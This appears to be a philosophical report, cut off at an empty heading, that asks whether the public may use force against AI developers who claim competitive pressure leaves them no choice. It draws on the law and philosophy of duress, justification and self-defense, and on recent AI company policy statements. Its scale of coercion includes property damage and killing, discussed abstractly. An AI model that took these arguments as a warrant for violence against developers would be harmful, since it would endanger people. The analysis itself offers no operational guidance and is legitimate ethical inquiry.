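# May the Endangered Public Forcibly Stop AI Developers Who Act Under Duress?

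## The question, and what developers say in their defense

The ethics of self-defense deals with when, and how severely, one person may harm another to stop a threat. The question is easy when the attacker is a villain, but harder when few people would want to punish the attacker. Suppose a criminal has seized A's child and will kill the child unless A shoots V, a stranger who has done nothing to A or the child. A picks up a gun. Most people would not blame A much, but V still seems free to fight back, and it would be odd to tell V to stand still out of sympathy for A.

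Some leaders of AI companies say, much as A does, that the technology could do enormous harm and that they would like to go slower, but their rivals leave them no choice. If this plea excuses them, may the people they endanger still stop them by force? If so, how much force may those people use, and may anyone else use it? These questions arise whenever the probability of catastrophe is more than negligible, and most of the tools for answering them come from philosophical and legal writing about people like A.

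### The gunman's case and its vocabulary

A justification makes an act permissible that would normally be wrong. An excuse is a reason to blame someone less, or not at all, for an act that is still wrong. A has an excuse. V had a right to live, and it was wrong for A to kill V even to save a child, but the criminal's threat is a reason to judge A less harshly. This kind of pressure is called duress, and it comes from a threat so serious that a reasonable person might have given in. Theorists usually class duress as an excuse because, as *A Societal Reliance Theory of Criminal Duress* puts it, people still disapprove of the act and do not want others to copy it. Courts accept duress less readily than moral opinion does. The general American rule, as summarized in Open Casebook, a collection of legal teaching materials, is that duress is a defense to any offense except murder, so A might well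 go to prison for killing V. This report is concerned with the moral excuse.

With higher stakes, A could offer a different kind of defense. If the criminal were going to blow up a full school unless A broke V's arm, A could claim to be acting permissibly. Philosophers call this a lesser-evil justification, which permits infringing someone's right because doing so prevents a much greater harm. The best-known example is a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless a bystander turns it onto a side track, where it will kill one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021), the person on the side track keeps the right not to be killed, which is why the harm prevented must be far larger than the harm done, and why many people think the victims of such choices are owed compensation.

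A threatener is anyone who will harm others unless stopped, whether or not they are at fault. If the wind blows a man down a well and he is about to crush V at the bottom, he is a threatener even though he is not acting. He is an innocent threat, meaning a threatener who is not to blame. A's position is less clear, since A chose to pick up the gun. Bazargan (2016), in *Defensive Liability Without Culpability*, counts people who knowingly do wrongful harm under duress as "minimally responsible threateners", who bear some responsibility for the threat but too little to be culpable.

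Most of the argument depends on one further term, liability to defensive harm. McMahan (2005), in *The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing*, calls a person liable to be killed when they have acted in such a way that killing them would not wrong them, and the idea extends to lesser harms. Liability in this sense is separate from owing damages in court and from desert. If A deserved to be shot, there would be a reason to shoot A even after the police had rescued the child and A had put the gun down, and hardly anyone believes that. Bazargan gives two conditions for liability: the harm must be necessary to achieve some good, such as stopping the attack, and the person must have forfeited the right against it.

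So the judgment that V may shoot back doesn't settle why V may do so. Perhaps A has forfeited the right not to be shot, and V wrongs nobody. Or perhaps A keeps that right and V may infringe it anyway, for some reason connected to the threat to V's own life. A passer-by with a rifle would need to know which explanation is correct, because a stranger may not share V's special reasons.

An excused racer, by analogy with A, is a developer who wrongly endangers the public but is excused, we assume, by competitive pressure.

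### Two pleas that developers run together

Developers tend to offer two defenses together. "We cannot afford to stop" is A's defense, and if it works, it excuses them. "Better us than a worse rival" is the defense of the bystander at the trolley switch, and if it works, it justifies what they do. According to the treatise chapter *Distinguishing Duress from Necessity* (2018), some courts and commentators treat duress as a branch of the lesser-evil defense, though the chapter itself favors keeping duress as an excuse. Agule's *Distinctive Duress* holds that duress is sometimes an excuse and sometimes a justification. The difference matters to the public because a developer who pleads duress concedes that it is wronging the people it endangers, while one who pleads lesser evil claims that those same people ought to want it to continue.

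The closest thing to a public duress plea came in February 2026, when Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave up a promise to pause. Since 2023 its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk, had tied stronger safeguards to more capable models. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the company had committed to halting development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, dropped that commitment. Semafor reported the next day that an executive had told TIME it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor added that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators. In a statement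 relayed by Firstpost, Anthropic cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had simply broken its word.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has described a similar bind. According to Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Tells OpenAI Staff Company May Slow Cutting-Edge AI Development*, he told employees in September 2026 that the company might slow down and would seek coordination with other labs, though an industry-wide agreement could run into antitrust law. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wanted a waiver from that law so that the companies could coordinate. The antitrust problem gives the duress plea some support, because people who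 each want to stop are trapped if they risk prosecution for agreeing to stop together.

Anthropic's account of its February decision involves more than pressure from other developers. In the post announcing the new policy, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, the capability thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of dangerous biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but slower studies, including an extensive laboratory trial, did not show that the risk was high. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, the safeguards that the old policy required at the highest levels might be impossible for one company to build. On the third point, Anthropic cited a report by the think tank RAND on protecting model weights, the learned numbers that make up an AI model and that a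 thief could copy. RAND judged its own top security standard "currently not possible".

None of these reasons is a threat of the kind that A faces. The difficulty of building the safeguards comes closest, because it is a claim of inability. But a company that cannot build the safeguards can still decline to build the model, as Anthropic had promised to do under its old policy. In its new policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic justifies not stopping by describing a "collective action problem". If one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research, and the world could end up less safe. This is a lesser-evil argument, because it claims that a lone pause would be worse for everybody, not that it would burden Anthropic more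 than anyone could ask it to bear.

The policy sets out a procedure for arguments of roughly this sort. Anthropic may judge that the industry as a whole is imposing a high risk and still go ahead, partly because its own systems look less dangerous in the context of its competitors' systems. It must then publish a comparison with its competitors, the benefits of continuing, and what it has done to press for regulation. If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, the board and a separate oversight trust must both approve.

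Amodei has since made the lesser-evil case himself. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that when many actors can build powerful AI, the "how" of building it "matters enormously", because the danger depends on how carefully developers train a model and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reports that in December 2026 Amodei supported a pause on the condition that it be a verifiable global freeze that includes China, and warned against a delay by the United States alone. In an essay published by September, Amodei had already stated the premise behind this condition, that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the United States and the world. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds the premise "more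 asserted than demonstrated" and asks which capabilities the lead would be in, how large it would be, and how long it would last. These are the right questions for anyone who pleads lesser evil, because the plea depends on evidence that the alternative is much worse.

Altman's language also leans toward justification. In a company post on November 30, 2026, he wrote, "We believe it is imperative to continue building smarter AI" (quoted in Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). He cited scientific discovery, medical treatments and national security. He was appealing mostly to benefits, and less directly to competition with rivals. His argument fits the lesser-evil pattern only insofar as those benefits consist of preventing some great harm that a slower developer would fail to prevent.

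On the whole, the companies claim a justification in their considered statements and offer the excuse mainly in remarks to staff and reporters. Few companies will say in writing that they are doing wrong and cannot help it. A developer can still use the excuse as a fallback, as a defendant might, by arguing that it was right to build and that, if it was wrong, its rivals gave it no real choice. But it cannot rely on both for the same act, because there is nothing to excuse in a justified act.

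### Whether competition is duress at all

Many people will deny that competition amounts to duress, and they have good arguments. *Excuse: Duress* quotes the Model Penal Code, a model statute for American legislatures, which reserves the defense for someone whom another person coerces by using or threatening "unlawful force" that "a person of reasonable firmness in his situation would have been unable to resist". A rival that trains a bigger model threatens nobody with unlawful force and demands nothing. A company that stops loses revenue, staff and influence, and its chief executive loses a job. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of a ban on superintelligent AI, supposes in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* that if Demis Hassabis tried to shut down Google DeepMind, he would simply be replaced. These losses are far less serious than the murder of a child, which is what A fears. Developers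 also chose to enter the race, whereas A did nothing to bring the criminal to the door. And developers do slow down when they decide to. Landymore reports that Anthropic put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and Altman said in September that OpenAI would slow down without waiting for Congress, according to Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman: OpenAI won't wait for Congress to slow AI down*. Anthropic wrote in February that the situation in which a lone pause would backfire "has not yet arisen". The best reply is that a six-week delay shows little about a two-year delay, and that a developer who sincerely believes a reckless rival would get everyone killed, including the developer's own family, fears something as bad as what A fears.

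The objections would probably defeat the plea of duress in court, and they may defeat it morally too. The plea is still worth granting for the sake of argument, because if people may forcibly stop a developer who has a good excuse, they may also stop one who has a bad excuse. Any limits that a good excuse places on force are also the strictest that a developer could claim without a justification.

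Even then, the developers' case differs from the gunman's in one way. The criminal who coerces A is fully to blame, and V would stop the criminal first if V could. The developers put pressure on each other, and each has the same excuse. If all their excuses are good, the public may face a grave danger for which nobody is fully culpable.

### The scale of force

"Force" here means any coercion that people use to stop someone. This is broader than ordinary speech, in which a fine is not force, but a fine rests on force. Yudkowsky quotes the humorist P. J. O'Rourke's point that people who do not pay their taxes get a fine, people who do not pay the fine go to jail, and guards shoot people who try to escape. The degrees of force that matter for AI are roughly as follows.

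1. Disclosure duties, such as the laws in California and New York under which large developers must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk.
2. Fines for breaking a rule.
3. Bans on training or releasing certain systems. Yudkowsky wants an international one, which would confine the specialized chips for large AI models to a limited number of supervised data centers.
4. Sanctions, which cut off a company or a country from chips, money or trade until it complies.
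5. Blockades, in which people physically obstruct a site or a shipment without breaking anything.
6. Damage to property, from a cut cable to the destruction of a data center.
7. Harm to persons, up to and including killing.

The scale ranks responses by the kind of coercion they use, and a higher rank does not always mean more harm. A fine that ruins a company may hurt more people than a smashed server, and sanctions on a country can harm millions who have no part in AI. The scale also does not show who is acting. An airstrike on an outlawed data center and an arson attack by one frightened citizen both count as damage to property. Yudkowsky would accept the airstrike as a last resort in enforcing a treaty but rejects the arson. He argues that people can foresee and avoid lawful force, and that private violence would not stop AI anyway.

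The public can often start with lower degrees of force because the danger it faces builds over months or years. Lower degrees of force are of little use to V, who has a gun pointed at them.

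## Why an excuse leaves the victim free to resist

Criminal law theorists have a rule that other people may help, but not hinder, someone whose act is justified, and may hinder, but not help, someone whose act is only excused. The rule holds up fairly well, and it would explain why V may shoot back at A. Because duress is only an excuse, the rule also supports the public in stopping a developer who pleads it, though less than it first appears to.

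### The resist-and-assist rule

The rule comes mainly from the legal theorist George Fletcher, who derives it from what each kind of defense is about. A justification concerns the act, while an excuse concerns "whether the actor is accountable for a concededly wrongful act" (Fletcher, quoted in Hurd's 1999 *Justification and Excuse, Wrongdoing and Culpability*). The facts that make an act right make it right for anyone who knows them, so a passer-by can join in.

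In *Justification Defenses And Just Convictions*, Schopp (1993) describes Spike attacking Mother Beneficence with a tire iron to steal the alms she has collected for the poor. She kicks Spike in the shins, and Dudley Doright runs up and punches him in the nose. The same reason justifies her kick and Dudley's punch, and Spike has no right to hit either of them back. An excuse doesn't extend to other people in this way. The criminal's threat makes it terribly hard for A to refuse to shoot V, but not for a passer-by, who would be freely choosing to help kill a stranger if he helped A.

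Fletcher's own test case, in the encyclopedia entry *Excuse: Theory*, is the prison escape. Since 1974 some American courts have allowed a defense to inmates who escape to avoid an attack, such as a threatened rape. Guards may use force only against unlawful challenges to the order of the prison, so they could not, for instance, use force to resist a lawful order to transfer prisoners. A guard who knows why the inmate is escaping must therefore allow a justified escape, which is lawful, but may stop one that is merely excused, which is still unlawful. Fletcher expects most people to say that guards have a right and even a duty to stop most such escapes, and concludes that the inmates are excused rather than justified.

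That argument starts from a judgment about resistance and ends with a classification of the defense, so using it for duress risks circularity. If the only reason for calling A's act excused is that V may shoot back, then the excuse cannot prove that V may shoot back. But there is a separate reason to call A's act excused. A kills one innocent person to save another, and it is hard to see what would make that the right thing to do.

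Other theorists accept the general picture. Under Paul Robinson's definitions, quoted in *Unjustified* (Chin 2009), justified conduct "is to be encouraged (or at least tolerated)" when similar circumstances recur, whereas people should avoid excused conduct even in the same situation. Joshua Dressler, who rejects parts of Fletcher's theory, agrees with Robinson that lawyers should care whether a defense is labeled a justification or an excuse.

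Fletcher also thinks that justifications guide the public on what it may do, while excuses guide judges and juries on whom to hold accountable. A court that excuses A therefore does not change what anyone else may do, and its verdict does not permit A to do the same thing again. Fletcher adds that a person who breaks the law counting on an excuse has a weaker claim to it, because the excuse depends on pressure having overwhelmed the person's choice. A company that drew up a two-year training plan on the assumption that it would be excused would have a weaker claim for the same reason.

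### Duress and unlawful force in legal texts

The American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code* (1985) allows victims to defend themselves even against an attacker who has a defense of duress. Section 3.04 allows a person to use force that they believe is "immediately necessary" to protect themselves against "unlawful force". Under section 3.11, force is unlawful if it is a crime or a tort (a civil wrong that the victim can sue over), or would be one "except for a defense" that does not amount to "a privilege to use the force". The section's examples of such defenses include duress, youth, lack of mental capacity and diplomatic status.

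Section 2.09, on duress, can get A acquitted without making A's shot lawful. It has no exception for murder, though most American courts make one. Under the Code, then, a jury could acquit A of killing V or, if V had been quicker, acquit V of killing A. A would be acquitted because it was so hard to refuse, but V would be acquitted because V was allowed to shoot.

According to *Justification versus Excuse*, a section of Dressler's textbook, the drafters doubted that they could draw sensible lines between justifications and excuses, and thought the extra complexity would not be worth it. This makes their definition more striking, because they still needed some such line to say whom a victim may fight.

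The Code, however, gives little support to someone who wants to storm a data center. It permits resistance to force that would be a crime or a tort if the attacker had no defense. Training a large model in compliance with current law is probably neither, and it is hardly "force" in the Code's sense. The Code does support the principle that a victim may resist an attacker who has an excuse, but applying that principle to AI developers requires a moral argument.

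In German law, the right to self-defense depends on whether the attack is *rechtswidrig*, or unlawful. Section 32 of the German Criminal Code permits the defense necessary to avert a present unlawful attack on oneself or someone else. Under section 34, which covers lesser evils, a person who harms one interest to save a substantially weightier one does not act unlawfully. Under section 35, which covers duress, a person who gives in to a danger to life, limb or freedom still commits an unlawful act, but does so without guilt (*ohne Schuld*). A victim may therefore use self-defense against someone who is excused under section 35, but not against someone who is justified under section 34.

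Section 35 also shows how personal an excuse is. Fletcher explains that it extends to dangers facing "relatives or other people close to the actor", on the theory that people who step in for strangers do so freely. A's child clearly qualifies. German law, unlike English law, allows this excuse even for homicide.

English law contains the other half of the rule, about helping. According to CPS's *Defences* (2018), guidance for prosecutors in England and Wales, the House of Lords held in *R v Howe* (1987) that a court can convict an accomplice of the full offense "even if the principal has the defence of duress". Suppose a gang threatens to kill a bank clerk's family unless the clerk empties the vault, and a friend whom nobody has threatened drives the clerk away with the money. The friend cannot rely on the clerk's defense, even if the clerk is acquitted.

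Chin thinks theorists make too much of whether the principal's defense is a justification or an excuse, because modern codes judge accomplices by what they themselves did and believed. Someone who means to help a murderer, but in fact helps a person acting in self-defense, should still be guilty of at least an attempt. Someone who reasonably thinks they are helping with a lawful act should not be condemned just because it turns out to be a crime. This seems right about punishment, but the distinction is most useful for deciding what people may do when they know the facts. An investor or chip supplier who knows that a developer is wrongly endangering the public, and helps anyway, would need an excuse of their own, because the developer's duress doesn't excuse them.

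### Whether duress is an excuse at all

All this assumes that duress is an excuse, which not everyone accepts. In a 2003 article that Chin cites, Westen and Mangiafico argued that it is a justification. There are two ways to argue for this view.

The older view treats duress as a branch of the lesser-evil defense. According to Finkelstein's *Duress*, its clearest proponents are the treatise writers LaFave and Scott. She adds that the English authority Glanville Williams seems to have agreed, and that the codes of four American states explicitly treated duress as a justification. The view does not fit A, who trades one innocent life for another.

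A more promising argument starts from the legal test of "reasonable firmness". If a reasonable person would have done what A did, it seems odd to say that A did wrong. The official commentary to the Model Penal Code, quoted in *Understanding Criminal Law* (2022), calls it hypocritical to impose a standard that judges would not affirm they "should and could comply with". The word "could" suits an excuse, but "should" suggests that giving in may be acceptable. Hurd (2018) observes that people under duress have little in common with the insane, small children or the mistaken, all of whom lack some understanding or control. A, by contrast, knows exactly what is going on. People under duress look more like people acting in self-defense, who are competent and have a hard choice to make.

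If duress is a justification and Fletcher's ban on resisting justified people is correct, V may not resist being shot. That is very hard to believe, because V has done nothing wrong and V's life is worth as much as the child's. Someone who holds that duress justifies will therefore want to give up the ban, at least here. They could say that A has an agent-relative permission, meaning a permission to give extra weight to one's own life or loved ones that strangers do not share. V has the same sort of permission and may use it to shoot back. The passer-by with the rifle cannot rely on such a permission, since neither V nor the child is a loved one of theirs, and will need some other ground for taking sides.

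There is also a good reply to the argument from reasonableness, which is that reasonable people sometimes do wrong. Agule describes the philosopher Gideon Rosen's proposal that people demand only basic moral decency of each other, not a perfect commitment to morality. A decent person might therefore do wrong by giving in to a sufficiently awful threat. On this reading, "reasonable firmness" measures how great the pressure was and leaves open whether the act was right. Ireland's Law Reform Commission (2006) similarly rejected weighing the harm threatened against the crime committed, partly because this would shift attention from the actor to the act, and it provisionally recommended keeping duress as an excuse. *Duress Is Not a Justification* (Huigens 2004) also takes the traditional side against Westen and Mangiafico. The traditional view seems stronger, at least for killings.

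Kent Greenawalt doubts more generally that justifications and excuses divide cleanly. According to Hurd, he thinks lawyers can at best distinguish "warranted" acts from unwarranted ones for which the actor is not to blame, where an act is warranted if the actor had good reasons at the time. On this view, both sides of a conflict can be in the right. Suppose a woman sees a man circling her house and reasonably believes that he has come to kill her and that shooting him is her only defense, but he is there to read the meter. She is warranted in shooting at him, and he is surely warranted in shooting back. In a real case, *People v. Young*, a man tried to rescue a teenager from what looked like two attackers, who were in fact plainclothes police officers making a lawful arrest. Greenawalt thinks that the rescuer deserved praise and that the officers were also justified in fighting him off. In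 another of his examples, no one is mistaken. John attacks Mike with a knife, and Mike draws a knife in self-defense. Arnold, who is much stronger than either, may grab both of them by the wrist and make them drop their weapons, although Mike was doing nothing wrong.

If Greenawalt is right, people may sometimes resist justified acts as well as excused ones, so V has, if anything, more freedom to resist than Fletcher's rule allows. People who hoped to be safe from resistance once they had shown that they were justified would be worse off, and they may include some developers.

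Hurd, who was Greenawalt's student, thinks that the rule can be saved by separating wrongdoing from culpability. On her view, an act is justified if and only if the best moral theory permits it, and the actor's beliefs affect only whether the actor is to blame. The woman in the house did wrong but was not culpable, so she has an excuse, the meter reader has a justification, and the two no longer conflict. This view strains ordinary language somewhat. Schopp reports Greenawalt's example of a forest ranger who burns a strip of woodland because every sign misleadingly suggests that a fire will otherwise reach a town. Hurd has to say that the ranger acted wrongly, though nobody could have made a better decision on the evidence. She accepts this because she thinks that the law needs more precise terms than those of "daily gossip". The disagreement makes little difference to the victim when the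 facts are not in dispute, as in A's case.

Other writers want to put duress in a category of its own. Agule's proposal, "distinctive duress", starts from the idea that good people do not notice everything equally. Good parents notice their child's needs sooner than a stranger's and are more easily moved by them. Because attention is limited, this is mostly a good trait, but it will sometimes lead a good parent to do wrong. Agule gives the example of Abra, a mother in a peaceful country with few opportunities, who wants to emigrate for her children's sake but faces a long queue. After weighing the pros and cons for several weeks, she submits fraudulent papers and jumps ahead of families whose children need the move just as much. An ordinary excuse does not fit her well, because she did not lose control and had time to think. She has no justification either, because the other families' claims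 are as strong as hers. Agule would still give her a defense, because her wrong came from a trait that people should want parents to have.

Two earlier proposals resemble this one. Finkelstein suggests that people under duress can accept responsibility, admit that what they did was bad, and still escape punishment because they acted from traits such as loyalty and prudence. She calls this a type of excuse. Schopp regards duress as a kind of complete mitigation, which is neither an excuse nor a justification.

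Another defense may suit developers better than the usual picture of duress. The head of an AI company who has thought about the race for years can hardly claim to have been overwhelmed, but might claim to have been too attentive to colleagues, or to the country, and not attentive enough to everyone else. This defense would not help much against resistance, though, because the act would still be wrong. Abra also acted wrongly, so an official who spots the forgery may reject her application, and the families behind her in the queue may report her, however good a mother she is. The victim's freedom to resist depends on whether the act was wrong, and writers who disagree about how to classify duress mostly agree that A acted wrongly.

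### From the excuse to the use of force

The case for stopping an excused racer can now be set out in four steps.

1. The racer has an excuse.
2. So what the racer is doing is wrong.
3. So the people it endangers have a right that the racer not do it.
4. So those people may use force to stop it.

The second step is part of what "excuse" means, and a developer who pleads duress has already conceded it.

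The third step is a little less secure, because an act can be wrong without wronging anyone in particular. Hurd points out that if the best moral theory is consequentialist, judging acts by their results, then people do wrong whenever they fail to do the most good they can, and it would be strange to say that somebody always had a right to the most good. But the racer's act is wrong because it exposes people to a danger of death that they never agreed to, so it is natural to say that it wrongs them. Some doubt remains about whether exposing people to a risk wrongs them if the harm never comes, but that doubt has nothing to do with excuses.

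The fourth step does not follow. People have many rights that they may not enforce by violence. If a friend promises to lend you a car and then refuses, the friend has wronged you, but you may not take the keys by force. The same is true of some rights against force. Under section 3.04 of the Model Penal Code, people may not resist an arrest that they know a police officer is making, "although the arrest is unlawful". Greenawalt gives a moral example. Megan is innocent of a murder, but the evidence against her is strong, and a judge issues a warrant for her arrest. Greenawalt says that she has a right not to be arrested but may not fight the officer who comes for her.

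The resist-and-assist rule was meant only to remove one objection A might make to V, that A is doing the right thing and so should be left alone. V still needs a positive reason why V may shoot A. V may not kill an innocent bystander, even if that is the only way to stay alive. Unlike the bystander, A has done wrong. But A is barely to blame, and someone could reasonably doubt that a wrong for which a person is barely to blame is enough to make it permissible to kill them.

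Finkelstein (1996), in *Self-Defense as a Rational Excuse*, found general agreement that people may defend themselves against insane attackers, who have as good an excuse as anyone, but she cites Michael Otsuka as a dissenter. Otsuka argues that because it is wrong to kill an innocent bystander to save oneself, it is also wrong to kill an innocent threat or an insane attacker. This view may well be mistaken, but it doesn't rest on a misunderstanding of what an excuse is. Someone who holds it can grant that the attacker is excused, that the attack is wrong and that the victim has a right against it, and still deny that the victim may kill.

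Many people think that V may kill the man whom the wind blows down the well, even though he does no wrong. If they are right, permission to use force does not always depend on wrongdoing, and perhaps it doesn't in A's case either.

Finkelstein thinks that killing in self-defense is itself only excused in the criminal law's sense. The law lets the defender do it but does not endorse it, because the defender is looking after their own interests. On her rationale, protecting other people has moral priority, so a passer-by who shot A to save V might have a stronger claim than V would. The agent-relative view suggests the reverse. Both views can accept that A has an excuse, but they disagree about what entitles anyone to harm A, which is a question for a theory of liability to defensive harm.

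How much the gap matters depends on the degree of force. Governments often coerce blameless people. The Model Penal Code lets legislatures attach fines to minor regulatory violations without proof of fault, because such a fine does not condemn anyone as a criminal. A developer's excuse is therefore a weak objection to a fine, and probably to a ban. But to justify killing A, V would have to show that A has lost a right that most people keep even when they behave badly.

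## Whether a person under duress may be harmed in self-defense

Philosophers have four main accounts of how someone like A could lose the right not to be killed. Judith Jarvis Thomson holds that a threatener can lose it without being at fault, Kimberly Ferzan holds that only blameworthy people lose it, and the other two accounts fall in between.

A's excuse may be full, leaving A blameless, or only partial. The difference hardly matters on Thomson's account, but on Ferzan's it determines whether A is liable.

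### Thomson: liability without fault

In *Self-Defense*, Thomson (1991) starts with a villain and removes, one at a time, the features that seem to explain why the victim may kill him. A man who has long hated you drives a truck at you in a meadow. You can't outrun it, but you have an antitank gun, and you may blow up the truck with him in it. Now suppose the driver bears you no grudge, and a villain has injected him with a drug that made him temporarily insane. Thomson thinks you may still fire, so the driver's fault can't be what made firing permissible. Finally, suppose you are lying on your deck when a villain pushes a fat man off the cliff above. If he lands on you, he will live and you will die. You can save yourself only by shifting your awning so that he bounces off it onto the road below. He isn't attacking you, or doing anything at all, but Thomson thinks you may shift the awning.

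The case of the fat man derives from Robert Nozick's case, in which the wind blows a man down a well and the victim at the bottom has a ray gun.

Thomson rejects the view that you would only have an excuse for killing the drugged driver or the fat man. On that view, you ought to let yourself die and would merely escape blame if you didn't, which she calls "an excessively high-minded conception of the requirements of morality". She also rejects desert as the reason you may kill the villain, since private citizens have no business handing out punishment.

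All three men will kill you unless you kill them. Thomson doesn't think this is the whole explanation, and what she adds is a claim about rights. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconstructs it, the argument goes like this:

1. You have a right not to be killed, and the falling man has no right to kill you.
2. So he has a duty not to kill you.
3. If he lands on you, he will fail in that duty and violate your right.
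4. Someone who will violate your right not to be killed unless you kill him has no right that you not kill him.

A bystander is not about to violate anyone's right, so you may not turn a runaway trolley away from yourself and onto a bystander. For the same reason, if villains starve you in a dungeon and then put a baby in with you, you may not eat the baby.

If Thomson is right, A is liable to be killed, however good A's excuse is. A's loss of the right not to be killed is "entirely impersonal", so both V and the passer-by with the rifle may kill A, and A may not shoot back at either of them. The same is true of an excused racer who will kill members of the public. But Thomson was writing about certain death, and she left open what people may do when a harm is only probable. She also thought that fault might matter for harms of middling size, so that perhaps you may kill a villain to stop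 him from taking your left foot, but may not kill an innocent person to prevent the same harm.

The best-known objection is that the argument seems to apply to falling stones. A stone has no right to kill you either, so the argument seems to imply that it has a duty not to, and that it violates your rights when it lands on your head. In *Self-Defense and the Problem of the Innocent Attacker*, McMahan (1994) bases a version of this objection on Thomson's own theory of rights. For Thomson, a person has a right when morality constrains how others may treat that person, but morality cannot constrain a boulder, a charging tiger, or the fat man in mid-air. McMahan later added that if the fat man merely broke your leg, he would not owe you damages under any conception of strict liability.

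Frances Kamm replies by restricting the principle to moral agents. People who think that the falling man has a right not to be killed presumably think so because he is a moral agent, and a stone isn't one. People can also fail in a duty without doing anything, as when you promise to meet a friend for lunch and forget. The example isn't perfect, since you could have written the lunch down and the falling man could not have done anything. Still, Kamm's restriction does exclude stones from the principle.

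This debate hardly matters for A, because nobody doubts that a person aiming a gun can violate a right. McMahan has another, more troubling objection, that Thomson's theory is "an ingenious exercise in begging the question". If V is a martial artist who could easily disarm A, then V may not kill A, and so A keeps the right not to be killed, which A would lose if V had no such skill. We can't tell which rights A has lost until we work out what V may do, which is what the theory was supposed to explain. Thomson needs some reason why people who threaten another person's right should lose their own, particularly when they are hardly to blame.

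### McMahan and Otsuka: responsibility without blame

Otsuka compares innocent threats with bystanders and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, because the falling man is no more responsible for your danger than a bystander is. *Libertarianism without inequality (4)*, a blog post about Otsuka's work, adds the case of someone who is under mind control or whose drink has been spiked with a powerful drug. That person may plan to kill you but is not responsible for the plan. The post calls Otsuka's ban on killing such people surprising and counterintuitive, and most people would agree.

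A case of McMahan's makes it easier to believe that killing an innocent attacker in self-defense is wrong. A mine collapses and traps two miners. Rescuers will arrive in five hours, but the air will last the two of them only three. One miner has a small tank of oxygen. If he caused the collapse in order to kill the other, the other may take the tank by force, even though this will kill him. But if he caused it by a faultless accident, most people would condemn killing him for the tank. The miner who caused the accident differs from an innocent attacker only in that his dangerous act is over, while the attacker's is still going on. It is hard to see how that difference could settle whether killing is permissible.

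If causing the danger isn't enough to make a person lose the right not to be harmed, something else must be. Otsuka and McMahan think it is moral responsibility, which a person can have without being blameworthy. Otsuka, as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, requires that the threatener be of sound mind, in control of their actions, and "aware of the dangerousness" of what they are doing. McMahan adds that the act must lack an objective justification, meaning one that holds on the actual facts and not just on the evidence.

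The case that defines the view is known as Mistake. A murderer has escaped from prison. His identical twin, who has done nothing wrong and has not heard the news, knocks at the nearest house to ask for a phone after his car breaks down on a country road. The resident, who has heard the news, takes him for the murderer, as anyone would, and raises her shotgun. Nobody would blame her, but most people think that the twin may kill her in self-defense if he has to.

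McMahan and Otsuka explain this by fairness. The resident took a risk when she chose to use deadly force on the assumption that her visitor was a killer, and the assumption was false. Now that one of them will die, it is fairer for it to be her than the twin, who took no such risk. McMahan thinks that when a harm cannot be divided, even a slight difference in responsibility can determine who should bear it.

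A easily meets Otsuka's three conditions, because A is sane, controls the gun and knows what it will do. Unlike the resident, A isn't gambling, because A knows that V is innocent. So V may kill A, and since the reason is one of justice between the two of them, the passer-by may kill A on V's behalf. Much the same is true of an excused racer, as long as the racer understands the danger. McMahan exempts people who could not have foreseen the danger. His example is a man whose phone a villain has secretly wired to a bomb, so that his next call will kill someone. Developers who publicly warn that their technology could be catastrophic, by contrast, do foresee the danger.

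McMahan also lists "Compelled Attackers", whose wrongful acts result from irresistible coercion, as a possible type of innocent attacker, but doubts that any exist. A person who kills a bystander to survive is under extreme duress, but McMahan finds it hard to believe that this does more than reduce the person's guilt. If he is right, A's excuse is only partial, and A is responsible and somewhat to blame. A developer who fears losing market share would have an even weaker claim to a full excuse.

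Bazargan, who counts people under duress among his minimally responsible threateners, agrees that they are liable but thinks their liability is limited. He calls the view that any responsibility at all for a deadly threat makes someone liable to be killed "draconian". On his own view, a person who bears a certain percentage of the responsibility for an unjust harm is liable to at most that percentage of the harm. If A were 40 percent responsible for V's death, A's liability could justify V in wounding A badly, but not in killing A. V may still kill A if nothing less will work, because killing someone who is already liable to serious harm is a lesser evil than letting that person kill someone who is liable to none.

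Bazargan reaches roughly the common-sense verdict, but his reason for the ceiling on defensive harm fits the resident better than A. He says that minimally responsible people are not liable to be killed because, on their evidence, they act as morality permits. That is not true of A, who has all the evidence and knows that the act is wrong. Bazargan also thinks that the resident is more responsible than a careful driver who loses control of a car, because the resident means to kill. A means to kill too and knows that the victim is innocent, so A's ceiling should be higher than the resident's, perhaps high enough to include death.

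Seth Lazar objects that people can't forfeit their right not to be killed by being so slightly responsible for a threat. The prohibition on killing is one of the weightiest in morality, and it would be strange if people lost its protection by doing something sensible and having bizarre bad luck. Other writers support the objection with a variation on Mistake in which the escaped twin is a notorious child-killer and the resident has a child in the house. Her evidence now indicates that she is morally required to shoot. It seems unfair to call this a gamble, because people can normally decline to gamble.

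The reply is that somebody must bear the harm, and the twin's claim to be spared is at least slightly better than the resident's. McMahan concedes that the corresponding difference in the case of the careful driver is "of comparatively slight moral significance". That is a weak reason to say that someone has lost the right to life, and Lazar's objection may well succeed for the resident. The objection is far weaker in A's case, because A's responsibility is slight only compared with the criminal's. A's shot will do just what A expects, so A has not had the kind of bad luck that Lazar describes. Nor can A say that morality required the shot, because parents' duty to protect their children does not extend to killing strangers.

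### Ferzan: only the culpable are liable

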